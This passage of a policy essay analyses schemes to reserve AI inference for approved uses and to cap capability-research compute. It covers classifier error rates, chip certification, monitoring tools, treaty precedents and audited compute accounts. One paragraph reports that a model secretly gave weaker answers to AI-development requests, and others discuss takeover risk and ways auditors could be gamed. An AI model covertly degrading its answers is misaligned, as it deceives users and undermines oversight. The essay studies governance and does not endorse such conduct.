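The power to refuse access would also need stricter control. AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Governments also influence the choice. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) describes selected organisations regaining access in June only after Washington agreed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. That may be reasonable for one company's product,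 but if a national agency controlled nearly all inference, a rejected clinic would have no other supplier, so it should be able to appeal to someone independent.

### When the check is wrong

Even a good classifier does badly when most requests are for unapproved purposes. Suppose people send a billion requests a day, 10% of them for approved purposes, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Of the 100 million proper requests, it refuses 5 million and admits 95 million. It also admits 5% of the other 900 million, which is 45 million. The unapproved share of what it admits is

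45 ÷ (95 + 45) = 32%.

Nearly a third of the admitted requests are unapproved, because the classifier had nine times as many unapproved requests as approved ones to judge. If the allowance covers only 100 million requests, these also take capacity from the approved ones. The company must turn away 40 million of the 140 million admitted requests, and if it does so at random, only 68 million approved requests get an answer, so the scheme would fail almost a third of the requests it was meant to protect.

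Licensing users first changes the mix of requests. Suppose licensed users send 100 million requests a day, of which 90 million are proper. The only other proper requests, 10 million a day, come from people without licences, such as patients at home, and the company refuses them all.

| How the company decides | Proper requests refused | Requests admitted | Unapproved share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
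| Classifier, 95% right | 5 million | 140 million | 32% |
| Classifier, 99% right | 1 million | 108 million | 8% |
| Licence only | 10 million | 100 million | 10% |
| Licence and classifier, 95% right | 14.5 million | 86 million | 0.6% |

Adding the classifier to the licence blocks 9.5 million unapproved requests but also refuses 4.5 million approved ones. If an unapproved request does no harm beyond using compute, the classifier is probably not worth adding, and occasional audits of licensed users would be better. It could be well worth adding if the unapproved requests help somebody build a dangerous model.

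These figures also don't account for users who try to cheat. The 95% classifier blocks 855 million unapproved requests a day. If users resubmitted a tenth of them with an invented medical story, and half of those got through, the unapproved share would rise from 32% to 48%.

Appeals couldn't correct many of these mistakes. The classifier refuses 860 million requests a day, including those it is right to refuse. If users appealed against 1% of the refusals and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the agency would need about 180,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Appeals over a lost licence or a badly drawn category would be realistic, but software would have to handle disputes about single requests. A doctor who needed an answer during a consultation would gain little from winning an appeal the next day.

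Biologists have already faced a strict check on their use of AI. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost all biology questions. It expected to block many harmless ones, but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August, it was still restricting biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme for life scientists. By November, approved life-science organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wanted their business, but still took about five months to open a general route for this one profession.

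Fable 5 also restricted help with cutting-edge AI development, a use that matters for any slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would secretly give weaker answers to such requests, which angered researchers who found this in its documentation. Anthropic then made the restriction visible, so that users could see when another model had answered. In a statement that the programmer Willison quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower, with fewer mistakes. A government would face the same conflict, because people can't appeal against a refusal they don't know about, but explaining why a request failed also helps cheats write better requests.

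### Chips that run only certified operations

Hardware could enforce some of these rules without a classifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe AI chips that run only code approved by an international authority. For example, the authority might certify and issue code for "Inference on the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server", meaning one model on one type of Nvidia machine. In November 2024 they thought this would take two to five years to develop.

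The design could use a device described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a second, secure processor housed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The authority would sign the certified code with a secret key. Before the AI chip ran a program, the second processor would check the signature and perhaps the date on the operator's licence. If anyone had altered the program, the signature wouldn't match and the chip wouldn't run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a simpler control, in which a chip stays in training or inference mode until somebody authorises a change.

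Certified code would be a strong way to enforce a training cap, since the authority could refuse to certify training programs. It is much less useful for reserving inference. A nurse's question and a spammer's go through the same certified model on the same chip, often at the same moment, because servers batch requests from many users. The requests differ only in their text, which the certificate doesn't cover. An operator could also have the certified model write training data for its successor, and the chip's records would show only that an approved program had run.

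The chips can enforce a purpose when the program can serve only that purpose. For example, an authority could certify a tumour classifier and be confident that hospitals would use it on scans. It could also certify a general model only with a particular filter, since the secure processor can require specified safeguards. Operators then couldn't remove the filter, but the filter would still make as many mistakes as before.

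Certification might also slow improvements in efficiency. Engineers constantly revise the software that serves a model, and each revision would need a new certificate. If a revision that made answers 10% cheaper waited three months for approval, people would go three months without the extra answers it made possible. Scher and Thiergart doubt that restrictions of this kind can be made secure on current hardware, so most existing chips would also need to be replaced or closely inspected. The opposite approach, banning only the calculations used in training, looks even harder. They estimate it would take 2 to 15 years and think it may be impossible, because training and inference use such similar mathematics.

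### Who can enforce the rules, and who reads the requests

Many of the other tools already exist. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, including licences, filters and limits on how fast each customer can send requests. Major providers already use commercial versions of 15 of them, so a government could require these quite soon. But this rating means only that the product exists. Ansari separately judges how well each tool would withstand someone determined to break the rules, and finds 13 of the 20 adequate against ordinary users with few resources, but only three adequate against users with the resources of a state.

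None of the tools is adequate against a state that runs models in its own data centres, and only three offer even partial protection. Most rely on whoever runs the model to report honestly and leave the filters on, which a cheating government wouldn't do. These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the tools and agreed exactly on five. The general pattern is easy to believe, and it means an approved-use scheme could work tolerably well inside one country and still fail as a treaty.

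A treaty would need checks that don't depend on the host government's honesty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes verification hardware in each country's data centres, together with a jointly verified data centre that can run calculations without revealing private data. Inspectors might use the joint centre to reclassify a sample of each country's requests. They would still have to check that no country had hidden some of its chips.

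All this checking reduces privacy. To find the 100 million proper requests in the earlier example, a classifier has to read all one billion, including questions about pregnancies, debts and difficult bosses. Ansari compares such monitoring to surveillance of communications and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy law allows monitoring detailed enough to be effective. Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, which a security firm can accept more easily than a psychiatrist's patients can.

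One remedy is to run the model and the classifier in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the hardware that even the data centre's operator can't read, and to report only the classifier's verdict. Ansari thinks providers could offer inference in enclaves within two or three years, but there is no legal framework yet for requiring it. Approving products or licensing users requires less reading of requests, which is a good reason to prefer either to approving each request by purpose.

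### Three treaties that reserve permitted uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the chemicals with the least peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, in Schedule 1. Each member country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. Most production must take place at a single small facility, which inspectors visit. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needn't declare their production. The allowance easily covers medical use of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical that is also a cancer drug.

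The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each country, whether Luxembourg or China, at most one tonne of the most restricted chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin. This limit causes little trouble because hardly anybody has a peaceful use for that much nerve agent. Phosgene is a better comparison for AI. It killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but industry now uses millions of tonnes a year to make plastics. The convention sets no ceiling for phosgene, but large producers must declare what they make and accept inspections. If a general-purpose model is more like phosgene than sarin, the treaty is a precedent for monitoring inference, but a poor one for rationing it.

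The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did impose a painful limit. It required rich countries to stop producing and importing new CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and sprays, by 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had until 2010. Members could exempt a use if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it and no acceptable alternative existed. A government nominated the use, an expert panel reviewed it, and the members approved an amount for each year. The main exemption, for asthma inhalers, came to roughly 10,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, about 1% of peak world CFC production.

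The exemptions for inhalers ended in the mid-2010s because manufacturers had found other propellants. Even so, Jena and colleagues (2015) found that privately insured Americans' average cost for a common asthma inhaler rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the CFC version left the market at the end of 2008. The new inhalers were still under patent. For inference, the obvious substitute is a model that does the same work with less compute, but a strict training treaty would hold back the development of such models. Exemptions meant to be temporary might then last as long as the treaty.

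Exemptions also attract people who don't qualify. In the 1990s, smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal. Someone refused access to AI might similarly claim to be treating a patient who doesn't exist. Farmers sought exemptions openly, because the Montreal Protocol allowed "critical" uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, where losing it would seriously disrupt a market. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, many of them for strawberry and tomato growers. If an AI treaty exempted uses that were important to business, software companies would apply too.

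The drug conventions come closest to reserving a good for medicine. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, each country estimates its medical and scientific need for opioids for the coming year and sends the figure to an international board. Imports and production must stay within the estimate, though a country can raise its estimate during the year if it explains why. The convention describes these drugs as indispensable for relieving pain, so medical use is supposed to come first.

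In practice, very few opioid painkillers reach the poor. Knaul, Farmer and colleagues (2017), in *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief*, found that countries distributed about 299 tonnes a year between 2010 and 2013, in morphine equivalent, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes, or 0.03%.

| Country | Milligrams a year per patient in need | Share of need met |
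|---|---|---|
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Mexico | 562 | 36% |
| China | 314 | 16% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |

The American figure includes a lot of harmful overprescribing by licensed doctors, so a licence doesn't guarantee proper use either. Money explains only part of the shortage elsewhere. Knaul and colleagues calculated that meeting the unmet need would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices rich countries pay. The international board rarely refuses a reasonable estimate, but many governments base their estimates on past consumption, so a country that used almost no morphine last year asks for almost none this year. Many also have few doctors who are allowed to prescribe it, and strict rules that make doctors afraid to do so.

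After a 1985 law in India threatened at least ten years in prison for some drug offences and required several licences to stock morphine, medical use of the drug fell by about 97% in 12 years. Hospitals had little to gain from supplying it and risked severe punishment for a mistake. Similarly, an AI company that was fined for every unapproved request it answered, but not for refusing proper ones, would set its classifier far more strictly than the 95% example assumes. To avoid this, a regulator would have to penalise wrongful refusals as well.

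Simpler licensing has helped in Uganda, which has let specially trained nurses and clinical officers prescribe morphine since 2004. Patients there receive far more morphine than patients in Nigeria, though still only about a tenth of what they need. A scheme for reserving inference could likewise license every clinic by default and investigate only those with unusual use.

Medical advice fits the opioid model better than any other use of AI. Governments already license the people who give it, and they can estimate next year's consultations fairly well. General-purpose software has neither advantage. Inspectors can weigh morphine and follow it from the factory to the hospital, but the same model and chips answer both approved and unapproved requests, and inspectors can't tell them apart by the amount of inference used. A government also can't forecast a proper national need for programming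 when demand for tokens is growing so fast. It would have to decide which programs were worth writing, often before anybody had tried to write them.

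## Rules that slow research by sending compute to customers

A government could slow AI research without taking inference away from anyone by requiring AI companies to use at least a certain share of their compute to serve customers. A chip serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time, so research would slow while users got more inference.

Such a rule would work against the companies' incentives. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, projected that a leading company would eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating training data and another 5 to 10% for running automated researchers. As models get better at research, a company may gain more by using an hour of chip time to develop its next model than by selling that hour to any customer.

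### From a pause to a 70% minimum

The AI Futures Project described several versions of the rule in August 2026, a week after over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter about pacing. The bluntest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for external inference. This would be easy to audit, since any other use of a chip would break the rule. But taken literally, a 100% minimum would also stop companies from doing safety research or testing their own models. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume.

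The next option sets two minimums, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, which is easier to check. The company would then have little reason to do its most valuable capability research within that 25%, because its rivals could read it. If it did so anyway, developers in countries without the rule could read it too. The government would measure how capable the models were and adjust the minimums.

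A third option, which the AI Futures Project would use instead of the minimums, restricts which models may do AI research. Companies could use a model for research only after waiting perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Amodei has proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh reports that Anthropic has already adopted a wait of 14 days and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A waiting period gives customers no extra compute, but it may work about as well against the danger. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, who co-wrote the August proposal, rates limits on research compute as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Its ideal is to use both, because a limit slows research immediately while a waiting period helps more in the long run.

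### Audited accounts and a cap on research

By November the idea had changed from a minimum for customers to a maximum for capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customers' use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
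| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap in this example is 20% rather than the 19% in the table because it also covers customers' conversations that the company trains on.

A cap on capability research is less restrictive than a minimum share for customers when customers don't want that much compute. Suppose a company has 100 chips and its customers can use only 28. If at least 70% of the chips in use had to serve customers, the company could run only 40 chips and would have to switch off the other 60. Under a cap on capability research, it could use those 60 for safety work or other work that doesn't make its models more capable.

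Neither rule works unless outsiders can find out what the chips are used for. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to keep a database of every job, recording who started it, which model and data it used, and how many hours it took on which type of chip. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with an estimate of its own error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it classified as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check the accounts. Larsen and Dean hope companies will eventually include the figures in their financial filings, so that misreporting would carry legal liability and directors would have a strong reason to check the figures.

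This is less intrusive for customers than an approved-use scheme. An auditor has to know that a hospital paid for inference and that the company didn't train on the results, but not what the hospital asked.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs accounts of this kind, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland also gives a reason to limit research as well as training runs. Like Bostrom, Lifland expects a sudden jump if researchers keep finding better methods while the runs are delayed, and adds that other countries could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Limiting research reduces both dangers, but it also prevents some discoveries that would have made models cheaper to run.

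### How much time a cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research, by a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable. One of the two plans they suggest is MIRI's treaty. Customers could therefore have a year of unusually generous service followed by the strictest of the training caps.

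A cap set as a percentage, unlike one set as a number of FLOP, allows more research compute as a company buys more chips, which is partly why the delay isn't longer. If the research share falls from 64% to 15%, the company needs 64 ÷ 15 = 4.3 times as many chips to do as much research as before. If its compute grew 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the world's inference capacity, it would regain its original research compute in about 14 months. It would still have far less than it would have had without the cap, but the amount would be growing at the same rate as before.

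Research speed falls by less than research compute, because people can also think harder about which experiments to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour stays the same, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% reduces the speed to

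(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 = 52%

of what it was. But more and more of the labour is AI, which needs chips too, and the cap covers AI agents that work on capabilities. If all the labour were AI and shrank in proportion to compute, the speed would drop to 23%. The same cap would therefore slow research more as AI replaced human researchers, which is when Larsen and Dean most want it slowed.

Tadepalli's own use of the formula also supports a cap. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli points out that researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Taking this into account reduces AI's share to less than half. If compute explains that much of the acceleration, limiting it should slow research a good deal.

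The formula suggests that customers would gain at first and lose later. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' compute rises 2.7-fold. If its value rises with the square root of the amount, as assumed earlier, they get about 1.6 times as much benefit on the first day, but their models then improve more slowly. Suppose again that quality would double every year without the rule, and that under the rule it grows only as fast as the research allows. Customers would then be better off under the rule for about 20 months if research labour was unaffected, or about 12 months if it shrank along with the compute. After that, the loss from slower improvement would outweigh the gain from the extra chips.

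The full pause gives a similar result. If customers and the misuse checks that go with them got everything except the idle chips, each would have four times as much compute. Customers who could use the extra compute would get twice the benefit from models that had stopped improving, so they would come out ahead for exactly a year. At that point, the doubled benefit would cancel the 50% loss that the earlier table showed for a training cap that held quality at today's level.

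### Why the idea appeals to opponents of regulation

A minimum for customers avoids most of the anger that an inference limit would cause, because it doesn't immediately make anyone's chatbot worse. It also resembles what some opponents of a slowdown say they want. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) credits Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with getting people excited about the idea by suggesting that Meta might shift compute from research to inference. Leicht finds a similar theme in David Sacks's recent scepticism about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors. He paraphrases Sacks as saying that companies should put more compute into great products and less into something they might not be able to control. Leicht doesn't quote Sacks, so this is weak evidence that Sacks would support a legal limit, especially as Sacks had dismissed Amodei's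 September proposal as regulatory capture.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, Zuckerberg writes that compute will always be finite, so using it for one thing means giving up another. He wants Meta and other companies to build enough compute to give self-improvement what it needs "to remain competitive" while still devoting "the significant majority" to people's own goals. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would fit the second aim well.

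If Meta's rivals spend 64% of their compute on research, Meta may need to spend about as much to remain competitive, leaving less than half for anyone else. A rule that bound every company would solve this, since each could do less research without falling behind the others. But Zuckerberg doesn't ask for one. He warns that any policy that slows American model releases, even by a month, could put American leadership at risk. The AI Futures Project replies to this kind of worry that slower American research would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, though it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from catching up through their own research.

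Zuckerberg also warns that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's chips. If so, a company using 15% of its chips for research could get 15 times as much intelligence from them as all its chips provide today. A cap on compute would delay that discovery but would offer little protection afterwards.

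Audited accounts also have supporters who are concerned about private power rather than extinction. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that Zuckerberg would let the companies that own compute decide how to divide it. Goodman, a law professor, wants them to disclose how much they control, who gets it (including themselves) and on what terms. Much of this disclosure would be the same as in audited accounts. Goodman also suggests that companies building data centres could set some compute aside for non-profits, local governments and schools. This would fill a gap in the AI Futures Project's plan, which guarantees compute to customers without saying which ones, so a company could meet a 70% minimum entirely with coding agents for large firms.

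### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Leicht accepts that limits on the inputs to research are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". He calls on governments to also prepare limits on the rate of progress itself and safety standards that companies must meet before going further. If governments don't prepare, he expects politicians to respond to an emergency with a blunt measure, such as ordering companies to put all their compute into external inference.

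Larsen and Dean had addressed the same worry a day before Leicht's post appeared. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They also warn that the accounts could become misleading without anyone lying, since staff naturally describe their work in whatever way the rule favours. They think further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

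How much a 6% error matters depends on the cap. If it means that 6% of a company's compute could go to research unnoticed, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much as the rule allows. By Greenblatt's formula, its research would go about 16% faster than it would at the cap, which is tolerable. Under the August minimums, which leave 5% for other work, the same error would let a company use more than twice its allowance. Stricter limits therefore need much better auditing, and it would be unwise to rely on a very low cap before auditors have practised on a looser one.

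Part of the difficulty is deciding, even in good faith, which compute to count. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this compute belongs in the developer's total, since the developer may not be able to move it to research. If a company uses 64 of its own 100 chips for research and a cloud partner runs its models on another 50, its research share is 64% when only its own chips count and 43% when all 150 do. Counting only the chips that a developer could redirect seems to fit the rule's purpose best.

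The rule also needs to cover the right companies. A new laboratory with no product has no customers, so a 70% minimum would stop it from doing almost any research, however harmless. Exempting small companies would fix this, but researchers at large companies could then move to exempt ones.

### What happens to the freed compute

If a rule covered only the specialist developers, moving 32% of their compute to customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would shift at most 8% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide, so the rule would move at most 1.3 million. Including Google DeepMind, which probably uses slightly under half of Google's chips, would add substantially more.

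Customers could probably use this much, though perhaps not immediately. They would have used it at once during the spring shortage, but by December some start-ups had more servers than they needed. Even if customers started with exactly as much inference as they wanted, demand that grew tenfold a year would catch up with a 2.7-fold increase in about five months. At 3.4-fold growth, it would take about ten months. Until then, companies could use the spare compute by cutting prices or letting models work longer on each request. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they ever had in training, which makes the second option more useful than it used to be. How much compute customers can use also affects the choice of rule, because in Gan's model it determines whether safety research should get its compute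 from them or from capability research.

Customers' payments could undo some of the slowdown. Suppose the value of inference again rises with the square root of its amount, and customers pay what the last unit is worth to them. A company that sold 2.7 times as much would then have to cut its price per unit by about 39%, but its revenue would still rise by 64%. If it spent the extra money on chips and its total compute grew by 64% as a result, a 19% research share would equal 31% of the original total, up from 19% before the expansion but still far below the 64% before the rule.

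Revenue also covers only part of the cost of research. Karpf notes that Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row by September, but Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, points to growing commitments to buy compute, competition from open-weight models and dependence on coding customers. A company in that position may need most of its new revenue for chips it has already promised to pay for. It also relies on investors, who might pay less for its shares if a law limited its research. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of Amodei's November plan, according to Parekh, so investors don't always treat slower research as bad news.

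The most serious objection is that sending more compute to customers could increase the harm done by a model that is already dangerous. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, lists press reports on a safety report that Anthropic published in September. According to the press reports, Iran had used Anthropic's AI to target American warships, Yemen's Houthis had used it to try to build ballistic missiles, and Anthropic had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons. These cases all involved models that people could already use, so a rule about research would have come too late to prevent them.

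More compute would help some kinds of misuse much more than others. Somebody who wants advice on building a weapon needs few tokens, as a clinic does, and can already buy them, so a 2.7-fold increase in supply changes little. The increase matters more for attacks that need thousands of agents working for days, such as searching the world's software for flaws. Tillman's finding is worrying here because if a model keeps improving with more compute than its developer ever gave it, safety tests at ordinary settings could miss what a well-funded customer can do with it.

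Larsen and Dean's example partly allows for this, because compute for detecting misuse rises in step with customers' use. Zuckerberg would add that defenders also get more compute, and he thinks it far more dangerous for companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He is probably right about software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first. The case is less clear for biology, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a patch. If the main danger comes from customers rather than research, a minimum for customers increases that danger, and a limit on dangerous uses would make more sense. A government that feared both dangers could let companies meet the minimum with older, safer models, although customers would then gain less from the extra chips.
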